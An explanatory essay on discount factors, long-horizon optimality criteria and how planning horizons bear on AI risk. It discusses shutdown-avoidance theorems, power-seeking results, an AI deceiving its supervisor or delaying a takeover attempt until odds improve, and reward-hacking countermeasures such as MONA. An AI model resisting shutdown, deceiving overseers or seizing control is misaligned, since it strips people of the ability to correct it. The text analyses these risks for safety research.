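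Blackwell optimality, which David Blackwell introduced in 1962, keeps discounting but requires a policy to be best for every γ close enough to 1. X has the higher discounted return when 1.01 · γ¹⁰⁰ is less than 1, which means γ below about 0.9999005. Y is better for every γ above that, so Y is Blackwell optimal.

| Method | Value of X | Value of Y | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 | 81.7 | 18.7 | X |
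| γ = 0.999 | 547.6 | 461.4 | X |
| γ = 0.9999 | 5,049.8 | 5,049.3 | X |
| γ = 0.99999 | 50,050 | 50,949 | Y |
| Average reward | 0.5 | 0.51 | Y |
| Overtaking | Ahead until step 10,100 | Ahead afterwards | Y |
| Blackwell optimality | Best for no γ near 1 | Best for every γ near 1 | Y |

Average reward does not depend on what happens in any finite stretch of time. A path that gives a reward of 0 for a million steps and 0.51 afterwards has the same average as Y. Similarly, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* notes that in simple environments, an agent can do anything for the first k steps and still have the best possible average, provided it behaves optimally afterwards.

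This neglect is most serious when the process can end. If humanity faces any constant yearly chance of extinction, however small, the long-run average is zero. The programme that halves this risk leaves the average at zero, so a planner using average reward would have no reason to adopt it. A tiny change in risk can also change the average abruptly. A fishing policy with a one-in-a-million chance each year of catching the last breeding fish has an average of zero, but without that chance the same policy has a positive average.

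The long-run average reward sometimes doesn't exist. Suppose one good step is followed by two bad ones, then four good, eight bad and so on. If good steps give a reward of 1 and bad steps 0, the running average swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever.

The overtaking criterion takes early steps into account but leaves some pairs of paths unranked. If one path gives rewards of 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, and another gives 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on, the path with the higher running total changes at every step, so the criterion can't rank them. In the waiting example, the criterion can rank any two collection dates, but the later one is always better, so there is still no best plan.

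Blackwell optimality puts no limit on the sacrifice that a tiny permanent gain can justify. If Y paid 0.500001 after the first century instead of 0.51, it would still be Blackwell optimal, even though it would need 100 million steps to make up its losses from the first century. At γ = 0.99999, X would have a much higher discounted return.

Dewanto and Gallagher describe other criteria between average reward and Blackwell optimality. The mathematician Arthur Veinott arranged them in a series in 1969. The series runs from average reward to Blackwell optimality, and each later criterion breaks some of the ties left by the one before. The second criterion, called bias optimality, compares the policies' averages first and then the total surplus each policy accumulates relative to its average. The extinction programme and its alternative both have an average of zero, so the surplus is the expected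 total, which is 990 for the programme and 500 for the alternative.

### How close to 1 is close enough?

Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, prove that every problem with finitely many states and actions has a threshold for γ above which every policy that is best under discounting is also Blackwell optimal. Such a policy therefore also has the best average reward. If designers knew the threshold, they could use ordinary discounted methods to find a Blackwell-optimal policy.

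Their proof builds on Blackwell's. For a fixed policy, the discounted value of a state is one polynomial in γ divided by another. The difference between two policies' values has the same form, so it is either always zero or zero at only finitely many values of γ. Only policies that follow one fixed rule need to be compared, and a finite problem has finitely many of these. So there is a last value of γ below 1 at which any two of them swap places, and above it the ranking never changes.

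This proof does not apply to the waiting example because the reward there depends on the date, which can take infinitely many values. For every γ, there is a higher γ at which the agent should wait longer, so no policy is best for all γ near 1.

Grand-Clément and Petrik also calculate an upper bound on the threshold for problems whose rewards and probabilities are fractions. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, tighten such bounds and extend them to games in which two opponents take turns. They compare only policies that differ in a single state, rather than all pairs of policies as in earlier work, and this gives simpler polynomials and better bounds.

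The threshold can still be very close to 1. In some specially constructed problems with n states, the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) has to be around 2^(n/3), which is about 1,000 for 30 states and a billion for 90. Discounted methods take longer to run as the effective horizon grows, so this approach can take too long even for small models.

The bounds can also be much larger than necessary. In a problem with no randomness, an effective horizon of 8Wn³ steps is enough to get the best average reward, where n is the number of states and W is the largest reward when all rewards are whole numbers. The choice between X and Y needs about 200 states, and W is 100 once the rewards are multiplied by 100 to make them whole numbers. The formula then gives more than 6 billion steps, although about 10,000 are enough.

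Designers also rarely know the exact probabilities. In a robust problem, the planner knows only a range of possible probabilities and prepares for the worst of them, as a forester might with uncertain regrowth. *Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) shows that a robust problem may have no Blackwell-optimal policy, because the values can keep oscillating as γ approaches 1. If the uncertainty about each action is separate, some policy always stays within any chosen margin of the best for every γ close enough to 1, and most ranges used in practice avoid the oscillation. If the uncertainties about different actions in the same state are linked, there may be no Blackwell-optimal policy even for simple ranges, and sometimes no policy with the best average reward either.

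### An objection to discounting in endless tasks

Some reinforcement learning researchers think the discounted objective is the one that is poorly defined. In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) consider tasks that never end, such as managing a warehouse's stock. They point out that, under the usual definition, a policy is optimal if it has the highest discounted return from every state.

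When a system can store a separate action for every state, such a policy always exists. Large systems can't do that, so they use a neural network or another compact approximation that can represent only some policies. The best policy may not be among these, and they may have no clear ranking.

Suppose a fishery program can follow only two rules. Rule A is worth 10 starting from a healthy stock and 2 starting from a depleted one, while rule B is worth 8 and 5, so neither is better from both states. If the designers give the healthy stock 80% of the weight, A has the higher average, 8.4 to 7.4. If they weight the states equally, B has the higher average, 6.5 to 6.

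Naik and colleagues argue that the natural weight for a state is how often the policy visits it in the long run. If the starting state is drawn at random with those weights, the expected reward at every step is the average reward r̄. The discounted total is therefore r̄ · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = r̄/(1−γ), which ranks policies in the same order for every γ. A planner that judged the forest from a random moment in its long-run history, instead of from today, would rank policies the same way whether γ was 0.5 or 0.999.

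Standard algorithms choose the action with the highest discounted value in the current state, so γ affects what they do. Naik and colleagues give an example with two loops, one with a reward of 1 immediately and the other with a reward of 2 after a delay. If both loops take five steps and the second gives its reward at the last step, these algorithms choose the worse loop whenever γ is below about 0.84. Raising γ towards 1 would solve this in theory, but learning becomes unstable and nobody knows the threshold in advance. Naik and colleagues therefore recommend maximising average reward directly.

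"Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem", the title of the paper by Naik and colleagues, claims more than their argument supports. If designers fix the starting state, the discounted return gives every policy a single score, and choosing the policy with the highest score is an ordinary optimisation problem. Naik and colleagues reject this option because it gives too much importance to the early part of an endless task. Their objection makes sense for a warehouse that passes through the same situations again and again. It makes less sense for an agency deciding whether to fell an old forest, which starts from today and may never be in the same position again.

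Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, translate rules about endless behaviour into average rewards. They use rules that no finite series of mistakes can break, such as "keep returning to the charging station". Their method reliably found optimal policies without restarting the task, including in cases where earlier methods failed.

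Guarantees for this kind of average-reward learning usually require that the system can get from any state to any other. Kazemi and colleagues relax this slightly by allowing states that the system eventually leaves under every policy. But their condition still excludes a fishery in which the fish can go extinct, because no policy brings them back. Hutter pointed out in 2006 that the real world doesn't meet such conditions, since someone who loses an arm cannot undo it. The guarantees therefore don't cover many of the harms that matter most to later generations.

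### Why equal treatment and the Pareto condition collide

Economists have asked more generally whether any method can rank all infinite streams of welfare while treating generations equally. They usually want the ranking to satisfy the Pareto condition and to be anonymous, so that swapping the positions of generations does not change a stream's rank.

If anonymity applies to infinitely many swaps at once, it contradicts the Pareto condition. For example, the stream 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ... is better than the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ... for generation 2 and the same for every other generation, so the Pareto condition makes it better overall. But both streams have infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so rearranging the generations turns one into the other, and anonymity makes them equally good. Economists therefore usually require anonymity only for swaps among a finite number of generations.

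Even this weaker requirement causes trouble. In 1965, the economist Peter Diamond proved that no complete ranking satisfies both conditions if it also has to be continuous, meaning roughly that tiny changes to everyone's welfare cannot produce a sudden jump in the ranking. In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra dropped continuity and asked only for a score, a number for each stream that is higher for better streams. They proved that no such score exists, even if each generation's welfare can only be 0 or 1. Their proof runs as follows:

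1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order, such as 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, and give one to each generation.
2. Choose a cutoff r between 0 and 1. In stream A(r), generations whose fraction is below r get 1 and the others get 0. Stream B(r) is the same, except that the first generation with 0 gets 1 instead. The Pareto condition gives B(r) a higher score, so there is a gap between the two scores.
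3. Choose a higher cutoff s. Stream A(s) gives 1 to everyone who gets 1 in A(r) and to infinitely many other generations. If the extra generation in B(r) isn't one of them, swap it with one that is. Anonymity says that the swap leaves the score of B(r) unchanged, and the Pareto condition then puts that score below the score of A(s). The gaps for r and s therefore don't overlap.
4. Every gap contains a fraction, and gaps that don't overlap contain different fractions. There would have to be at least as many fractions as cutoffs. But the cutoffs are all the real numbers between 0 and 1, and Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that there are more of those than fractions.

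This matters for AI because an objective is a score, and no reward function, however its rewards are added up, can give every endless stream a score that satisfies both conditions.

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete ranking without a score exists. His proof relies on the axiom of choice, which can establish that something exists without showing how to construct it. William Zame in 2007 and Luc Lauwers in 2010 showed that any such ranking would produce a kind of set that mathematicians cannot construct explicitly, so nobody can write the ranking down or program it.

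These theorems cover every conceivable stream, but a real planning problem produces far fewer. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, bias optimality can rank any two policies that follow a fixed rule, and it satisfies both conditions for the expected rewards they produce. As γ approaches 1, giving one generation an extra unit of welfare adds almost a full unit to the discounted total, so the Pareto condition holds. Swapping two generations changes the total by an amount that shrinks to zero, so anonymity holds too. Blackwell optimality violates anonymity, but only when everything else is tied, where it prefers the earlier of two equal rewards. Designers with a finite model can therefore treat generations equally by comparing the average first and then the surplus, but then any permanent gain outweighs any temporary sacrifice.

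### Chichilnisky's compromise

In 1996, Graciela Chichilnisky proposed a criterion that limits both kinds of neglect. She required that neither the present nor the far future should be a "dictator", meaning that neither should settle every comparison by itself. Discounting fails the first requirement, because the generations before some date decide any strict preference, whatever happens after it. Average reward fails the second, because no finite number of generations can affect it. Her criterion adds the two parts together. With average reward as the long-run part, it is

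W = θ · (1−γ) · Σ γᵗ·uₜ + (1−θ) · (long-run average)

Here uₜ is the welfare of generation t, and θ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the discounted part. The factor 1−γ puts both parts on the same scale.

For γ = 0.99, the discounted part is 0.817 for X and 0.187 for Y, while the long-run parts are 0.50 and 0.51. X is better unless θ is below about 1.6%. Unlike Blackwell optimality, this criterion therefore limits the sacrifice that a small permanent gain can justify, but it violates anonymity because the discounted part still favours earlier generations.

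Combining a discounted sum with a long-run term also brings back the problem of waiting forever. Suppose the fishery's designers use a discount rate of 1.5% and give some weight to the long-run catch. The discounted part is highest with a stock at 25% of carrying capacity, and the long-run part with a stock at 50%. The program can keep the stock at 25% for a while and then let it recover. A recovery in year 1,000 does as much for the long-run catch as one in year 100, and it lowers the discounted part less. Delaying the recovery further is always better, so no best plan exists. A program that makes a new plan every year might never let the stock recover.

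### The horizon of an ideal agent

Hutter ran into the same difficulty when he designed AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that no computer can run exactly. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Hutter wanted a theory without adjustable settings, but the agent still needs a horizon, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* finds a drawback in every option.

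Someone has to choose a fixed lifetime in advance, but people often decide how long to run a system only after seeing how well it works. A constant γ replaces the lifetime with another arbitrary time scale, 1/(1−γ). Removing the time limit gives an elegant theory, but the resulting agent can postpone its reward forever.

Another option is to let the horizon grow with the agent's age. If the weight on step k is 1/(k(k+1)), half the weight that remains at step k falls within the next k steps. Hutter finds this appealing because people seldom plan further ahead than they have already lived. The weights are tied to fixed dates, so the agent doesn't abandon its plans. But after running for 10 years, a forest-management program with yearly steps and these weights would give a person a century away only 0.9% of the weight of a person today. After 100 years, it would give them 25%. Reinstalling the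 software would return the weight on later people to its low starting value.

Hutter favoured giving time step k a weight of 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number k. The agent's horizon then grows faster than any function a computer could calculate. Steps whose numbers are easy to describe, such as 1,000,000, also get more weight than typical steps of similar size. That is harmless in a theory of intelligence, but it would be a strange way to weight people's welfare.

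He wasn't sure how important the choice of horizon was. Any very large number that is simple to describe might do, or the horizon might turn out to be a central problem for planning in any AI system. Researchers still usually fix a discount factor. For example, Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe an ideal agent that predicts its own future rewards without modelling its environment, and they discount those rewards by a constant γ below 1.

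### Systems with a finite life

Every real system eventually stops, so its own rewards never add up to infinity. But the people it affects may long outlive it, and a designer who counts their welfare needs an estimate of how long humanity will last. If the yearly chance of extinction never falls below some positive level, the expected total welfare is finite even at γ = 1.

Uncertainty about the hazard can make the total infinite again. Under the hyperbolic formula for an unknown hazard with a mean of 1% a year, the chance of survival falls towards zero so slowly that the expected number of future years is infinite. Any physical limit on how long people can exist makes the expected total finite, and the size of the limit matters little. A limit of a billion years gives an expected total of about 1,600 years, and a limit of a trillion years gives about 2,300.

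These estimates can reverse the choice between X and Y. With a mean hazard of 1% and no other discounting, X is better unless people could last more than about 10³² years. With a mean hazard of 0.01%, Y is better if they could last more than about 17,000 years. The three criteria that favoured Y assumed that the rewards would certainly continue forever. For a real system, the estimate of the hazard matters far more than the choice between average reward, overtaking and Blackwell optimality.

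Designers can also avoid an infinite horizon by planning a fixed number of years ahead and moving the end date one year later each year. This works well in Clark's fishery. The program always plans to catch every fish 100 years from now, but that date never arrives, so the stock stays at half of K. In the waiting example, the same method makes the agent wait forever. Designers can tell the two cases apart by running the system in a simulator for much longer than its planning horizon and checking whether it ever receives the rewards it plans for.

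## Does a longer planning horizon make an AI more dangerous?

A fishery program that discounts at 0.1% a year leaves almost twice as many fish in the sea as one that discounts at 1.5%. It also has more to lose from being replaced. If its owners switch to the 1.5% program, its objective counts the change as a loss of about 220 years' worth of the largest sustainable catch. A program with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 would fish the sea empty, and its objective would count the same switch as a loss of only about 26 years' worth.

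The patient program has this stake because it counts later people, and its owners may have chosen its discount rate so that it would. If it could influence whether they replace it, its objective would favour using that influence. Several researchers have tried to work out how general this problem is and how much it depends on patience.

### What a patient agent would pay to stay switched on

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about such agents. When he writes that an agent prefers something, he means only that it acts as if it does.

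One theorem covers an agent that can affect only the chance that someone presses its shutdown button. The agent will lower that chance if it prefers to keep running and raise it if it prefers to be shut down. Another theorem shows that competent agents will usually have one of these preferences. Suppose an agent searches for facts and, among runs of the same length, prefers finding more facts to finding fewer. If a run can be short or long and can produce 0 to 5 facts, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of them. If it were indifferent between a short run with three facts and both a long run with two and a long run with three, it would also have to be indifferent between the two long runs, which contradicts its preference for more facts.

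Tampering with a button usually costs time and computing power, so an agent might prefer to keep running and still leave the button alone. Thornley's Third Theorem deals with those costs. It measures how far the agent achieves its goals at each step with a number, and it assumes four things:

- The agent's preference between two outcomes does not depend on what else is on offer.
- The agent is indifferent between two runs with the same achievement at every step and the same moment of shutdown.
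- For any two outcomes, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent, a condition called completeness.
- If the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.

The agent must also be patient in at least some situations. A patient agent would give up some amount now for a larger gain later, and it would refuse the same amount extra now if the later loss were large enough.

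The proof compares a run that achieves i now and j later with a run that achieves i now and then ends when someone presses the shutdown button. By completeness, the agent either prefers one of these runs or is indifferent. If it prefers to continue or is indifferent, it likes continuing even better when giving up e now brings a larger gain later, so it would give up e to avoid shutdown. If it prefers shutdown, it would give up an extra e now to be shut down and avoid the poorer later step. Either way, the agent would give up something to affect whether the button is pressed, and the more patient it is, the more it would give up.

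In Thornley's numerical example, a useful fact-finding agent should prefer finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first. Suppose it is also indifferent between shutting down after the first step and running for a second step in which it finds nothing. It then prefers finding nothing at the first step and 101 facts at the second to finding 50 facts at the first and being shut down. So it would divert all the resources it could have used to find those 50 facts to keeping the shutdown button from being pressed.

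If the agent maximises the discounted total of facts and counts nothing after shutdown, it will make that choice at any γ above 50/101, or about 0.495. The table gives the most it would sacrifice at other values of γ.

| γ | Facts given up now to find 101 at the next step | Facts given up now to find 101 at every later step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 101 |
| 0.9 | 90.9 | 909 |
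| 0.99 | 99.99 | 9,999 |
| 0.999 | 100.9 | 100,899 |

The last column rises with the effective horizon, so raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the agent willing to give up ten times as much. But the first row shows that impatience isn't a reliable safeguard. If the agent gives up less than one fact by sending its supervisor a misleading email, it will send the email even at γ = 0.01.

Thornley considers training impatient agents with a discounted reward and calls the idea promising. But an agent with too little patience is not very useful, and the more patient an agent is, the more it would give up to affect the shutdown button. The approach works only if people can ensure that tampering with the button actually requires a greater sacrifice than the agent would make.

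He is also sceptical about training an agent to dislike tampering. Developers could give it less reward whenever it blocks someone's access to the button, but it might learn to avoid only the methods they tested. It could still hide its behaviour, argue misleadingly against shutdown or build a decoy button. Its dislike might also be strong enough to prevent tampering during training but too weak when the agent has a much larger opportunity. Greater patience makes both failures more likely, because a patient agent gains more from finding a new method and has more reason to override its dislike.

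The theorem does not apply to agents that break one of its conditions, such as the agents with incomplete preferences that Thornley has been exploring. Many language models are also not coherent enough to meet the conditions. But the leading commercial models were more coherent than small ones in the tests of time preference, so the conditions may fit later systems better.

### Keeping options open

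In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define the power of a state as an agent's average ability to achieve many different goals from there. To calculate it, they take the value of the best plan from the state under each possible reward function, subtract the reward for already being there, and average the results. They then multiply by (1−γ)/γ, which turns a discounted total into an amount per step.

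Suppose rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. A dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A state where the agent can stay, or move to a neighbouring state and stay there, has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. If the agent has to step back from the neighbouring state after each visit, its power falls from 2/3 when γ is close to 0 to 0.58 as γ approaches 1.

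The theorems define "most" reward functions by shuffling which states get which rewards. One action tends to be optimal compared with another if, for any reward function, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour it as favour the other.

Turner and colleagues prove that for every discount factor γ from 0 to 1, keeping more options open tends to be optimal and to give an agent more power. This result requires that the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy, step for step, of all the futures available after the other. Few realistic environments have that structure.

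"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" includes a result on shutdown that covers a wide range of environments, but it concerns agents that maximise average reward over the long run and so ignore anything temporary. These agents tend not to end up in any one particular state where they would stay forever. Shutdown is usually such a state, so they tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, moving straight into a ghost ends the game, while other moves keep thousands of long-run patterns of play available. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

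For agents with γ slightly below 1, Turner and colleagues prove only part of the corresponding result. Power changes smoothly with γ, so an action that gains power at γ = 1 also gains it when γ is close enough to 1. They only conjecture that optimal policies with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

A simple case shows how much γ can matter. An agent can shut down and receive the reward of the shutdown state forever, or it can walk down a corridor of d steps to 99 rooms and stay in any of them. All rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, so the average reward is 0.5 for a step in the corridor and 0.99 for the best room. The chance that shutdown is the better choice is then 0.5 − 0.49·γᵈ.

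| γ | Shutdown is better, 1-step corridor | Shutdown is better, 100-step corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25.5% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 5.9% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 1.5% | 32% |
| 0.999 | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| 0.9999 | 1.0% | 1.5% |

A longer horizon adds risk mainly where an agent would need a long time to benefit from staying on. If the rooms it can reach by staying on are close, an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 already avoids shutdown for most reward functions, and more patience changes little. If those rooms are 100 steps away, the same agent is on average indifferent to shutdown, and whether an agent tends to avoid it depends almost entirely on patience.

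*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) examines how the most power-seeking action changes with γ. In simple environments with γ = 0, that action leads to the state with the most immediate next moves. At γ = 1, staying put gains as much power as any other action, because a completely patient agent loses nothing by moving later. Short-sighted agents may therefore tend to gather short-term power, and far-sighted agents long-term power.

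### Do these results describe trained systems?

AI designers don't draw rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, that trained systems are rarely optimal, and that their model assumes the agent sees the whole state of its environment. They also say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power, in their sense, takes power away from others.

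Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks these gaps are too wide for the theorems to support fears of catastrophe. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. For example, money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the law.

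He then shows how much the shutdown result depends on how a modeller represents the environment. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that agents will tend to go there, so designers could solve the problem by telling agents about Dreamland. But if a sophisticated agent would treat all kinds of sheep-counting as much the same, the number of states in a region is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

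The corridor example fails in the same way. If shutdown led through an equally long corridor to 99 sheep-counting rooms, half of all reward functions would favour shutdown at every γ, so patience would have no effect.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, whatever a shuffled version of them would favour. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to the available crimes makes more shuffles of his values favour crime, but it does not make him more likely to commit one. To predict an agent's behaviour, researchers need to know which values training tends to produce.

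For evidence about training, Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused, giving sensible reasons. This is weak evidence of how it would act, since a model may not act the way it answers. His stronger point is that the known cases of learned goals going wrong mostly involve very simple systems, such as an agent that collected keys and ignored the chests they opened.

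In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives agents randomly selected desires and still finds some biases, including towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping the desires they have. But according to Thorstad, Gallow doubts that disempowering people would keep an agent's options open, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the bias towards keeping one's desires, arguing that a rational agent has no general reason to protect its goals from change.

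*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* answers the objection that real systems are not optimal. It covers decision rules ranging from optimal to random, including ones that learn from their environment, and shows that they tend to seek power whenever changing their settings can easily redirect them towards different goals. It does not show which goals training will select.

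Thorstad's objection to counting shuffles doesn't apply to Thornley's Third Theorem, which takes an agent's preferences as given. But the theorem shows only that a patient agent would give up something to affect its shutdown. An agent that would give up 50 facts to keep running might still be unwilling to harm anyone to do so. It is therefore much better established that patience leads an agent to make sacrifices for control over the shutdown button than that it leads to catastrophe.

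### A proposed ban on long-term planners

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and colleagues argue for regulation before these questions are settled. They are most worried about reinforcement learning agents that plan over long horizons far more effectively than people do. If such an agent aims to maximise reward and people may withhold that reward, it has a strong incentive to take people out of the loop if it can. They extend the worry to long-term planning agents in general.

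Cohen and colleagues do not think testing can solve the problem. To find out whether a system would escape control if it could, testers have to give it a real chance to escape, which is dangerous, or a fake one, which a capable system might recognise. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from CHAI, a Berkeley research centre where Cohen worked, presents this as the central dilemma. Cohen and colleagues propose that governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory.

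The ban on long-term planners would depend on capability as well as horizon. A forest program with γ = 0.999 plans a thousand years ahead in a simple simulation, but nobody expects it to outwit its owners. A language model trained on tasks that end within hours might be far more capable and have no explicit long-term objective. Regulators would have to decide which of these models count as long-term planners, and γ would not help them, because engineers usually set it to 1 within a task.

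*Position* (2025) calls in its full title for regulating AI agents by their autonomous action sequences. A regulator can record what a system does without human involvement, but cannot directly observe how much weight it gives to distant outcomes. However, a system can take a long sequence of actions toward a goal that ends tomorrow, and a system with a long planning horizon may need only a few actions to do lasting damage. A rule based on action sequences would therefore cover a different set of systems than one based on planning horizons.

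Thorstad objects to basing policy on the existing arguments, because measures on this scale need equally strong support. A ban would also have a downside for later generations. Taken literally, it would rule out a highly capable planner even if its designers had given it a low discount rate to protect people not yet born. Cohen and colleagues could reply that a system nobody can safely test is a poor way to protect those people.

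### Growing rich by waiting

A patient AI could also gain control of resources legally, without deceiving anyone or resisting shutdown, by saving more than others do. In his 1928 paper on saving, Ramsey concluded that a society whose members discount at different rates would divide into two classes, with the thrifty enjoying all they could want and everyone else at subsistence level. In 1980 the economist Robert Becker proved a version of this result. If households cannot borrow against their future wages, the most patient ones end up owning all the capital, and the rest live on their wages.

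With logarithmic utility, a saver spends a fraction δ of their wealth each year, so the wealth grows at the rate of return minus δ. If two savers earn the same return, the wealth of one with δ = 0.1% grows 1.4 percentage points a year faster than the wealth of one with δ = 1.5%. The ratio of the first saver's wealth to the second's therefore grows by a factor of about 4 in 100 years and about 1,100 in 500. A patient saver that began with 1% of all wealth would have about 4% after a century, half after about 330 years and 92% after 500.

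These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. With η = 2 instead of logarithmic utility, the gap in growth rates halves, and the factor after a century is only 2. Investment skill could matter much more than patience. A system that earned five percentage points more than everyone else would get ahead by a factor of 4 in 28 years, even if it were no more patient.

No published analysis seems to apply Becker's result to the discount factors of AI systems. The economist Philip Trammell has used similar reasoning about philanthropists, who can gain influence by investing while less patient donors spend. An AI running an endowment for future generations would be in much the same position. Even a planner that counts everyone equally has reason to keep investing as long as its returns are good, so the AI could gain influence this way without having a bad goal.

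For now, people or companies own whatever an AI invests, so their impatience limits how long the money accumulates. Governments can also step in. When the London merchant Peter Thellusson died in 1797, his will left most of his fortune to accumulate for decades before any descendant could have it. Estimates of how large the fund might become alarmed Parliament, which passed a law in 1800 limiting such accumulations. The law did not apply to Thellusson's will, but legal fees and poor management consumed most of the growth.

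Losing relative wealth to a patient saver is less serious than losing the ability to shut down an AI. In Becker's model, impatient households consume more at the start and keep their wages. If AI did most of the work, wages might no longer support them, and owning capital would matter much more.

### When patience restrains an agent

A patient agent has more to lose from a conflict or a damaged reputation. Suppose an AI gets 3 at every step while it cooperates with its owners. It could cheat once for 5, after which they would stop trusting it and it would get 1 a step. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1−γ), and cheating is worth 5 + γ/(1−γ), so cooperation is better whenever γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0.99, cooperating is worth 300 and cheating 104. At γ = 0.3, cooperating is worth 4.3 and cheating 5.4, so the impatient agent cheats.

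This argument assumes that the owners notice the cheating and can still respond. Suppose instead that the AI could spend 10 steps, with no reward, on an attempt to take control. Success would give it a reward of 5 per step forever, and failure would give it nothing. The attempt is better for the AI than cooperating if its chance of success is above 0.6/γ¹⁰. At γ = 0.9 this threshold exceeds 100%, so the AI never tries. The threshold falls to about 66% at γ = 0.99 and 61% at γ = 0.999.

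The patient agent can also wait for better odds. With γ = 0.99 and a 70% chance of success today, an attempt is worth an average of 3.17 a step, compared with 3 for cooperating. If the agent expects a 95% chance in 50 steps, cooperating until then and trying later is worth 3.78. Its owners would learn very little from its good behaviour in the meantime. Patience therefore discourages offences that people can punish afterwards, but it can encourage a slow attempt that would leave nobody able to punish the agent.

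Short horizons have their own dangers. In Clark's fishery model, the impatient planner destroys the fish stock. It also has little reason to protect its reputation, because it gives little weight to the years in which people would hold the loss against it. An AI may also need only minutes to do serious damage.

Suppose a group of AI agents taking a cybersecurity test worked together for days to break into another company's computers, trying to learn how the test was scored.

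A motive like that doesn't require an agent to care about anything after the test ends. Such a break-in would be evidence that the agents can carry out long, complicated tasks, but not that they give weight to outcomes years away. To show that, investigators would need to see agents accept a worse score in return for some advantage after the test.

Longer tasks could eventually produce longer horizons, though. If developers train agents on projects that last for months and score only the final result, training will reward agents for accepting losses in the first week to do better in the last. This is the patience in Thornley's theorem. An agent shut down halfway through such a project also gets no score.

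## Can an AI with a short horizon still take account of later people?

A system that counts only the near future gains little from resisting shutdown or from a plan that takes years to produce results. It also has no reason to leave anything for people born later. A fishery program with γ = 0, whose reward is this year's catch, catches every fish it can in its first year.

A short horizon forces an AI to ignore later people only if the same number sets both how many steps ahead the system optimises and how far ahead somebody looks when judging each step. Designers can set the two separately.

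Suppose the sea in Clark's fishery can hold 1,000 tonnes of fish and now holds 500. The program keeps γ = 0, but its yearly reward is the tonnes it catches plus an overseer's score for the fish it leaves. The overseer predicts next year's stock and values each tonne the same as a tonne caught, discounted by one year at the overseer's own rate. Leaving another tonne raises the reward if the growth it adds over the year exceeds that rate, which is Clark's condition for the best long-run plan.

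| Overseer's yearly discount rate | Fish the program leaves (tonnes) | Catch in each later year (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| No score for fish left | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 483 | 7.5 |
| 1.5% | 250 | 5.6 |
| 3% | 0 | 0 |

The program never optimises beyond the current year, but under a patient overseer it leaves as many fish as a planner with γ = 0.999. This resembles Pitis's result that a designer can lower γ and compensate with a bonus for whatever an action leaves behind. Here the bonus comes from the overseer's judgement, so nobody has to solve the long-run problem before training starts.

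### How MONA works

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", presents a training method built on this separation. The paper is about multi-step reward hacking rather than later generations. In this kind of hacking, a system earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want, and no single step would have been enough.

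The method works as follows:

1. The system takes one step, such as a reply in a conversation or a request to a website.
2. An overseer, either a person or another model, judges how much the step is likely to help with the rest of the task. The overseer does not wait to see what happens.
3. The system's reward for the step is this approval plus any immediate reward.
4. The training algorithm makes highly rewarded steps more likely. It passes no credit back from later steps, which is the same as setting γ = 0.

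Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow, so it can reinforce a move that sets up a later trick even if no overseer would have seen the point of it. Under MONA, a move that looks useless to the overseer gets no credit for what it makes possible later.

The trained system can still carry out long plans, as long as each step looks sensible to the overseer. In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish foresight that comes from the reward, which people control, from foresight that comes from optimisation, which people may not understand.

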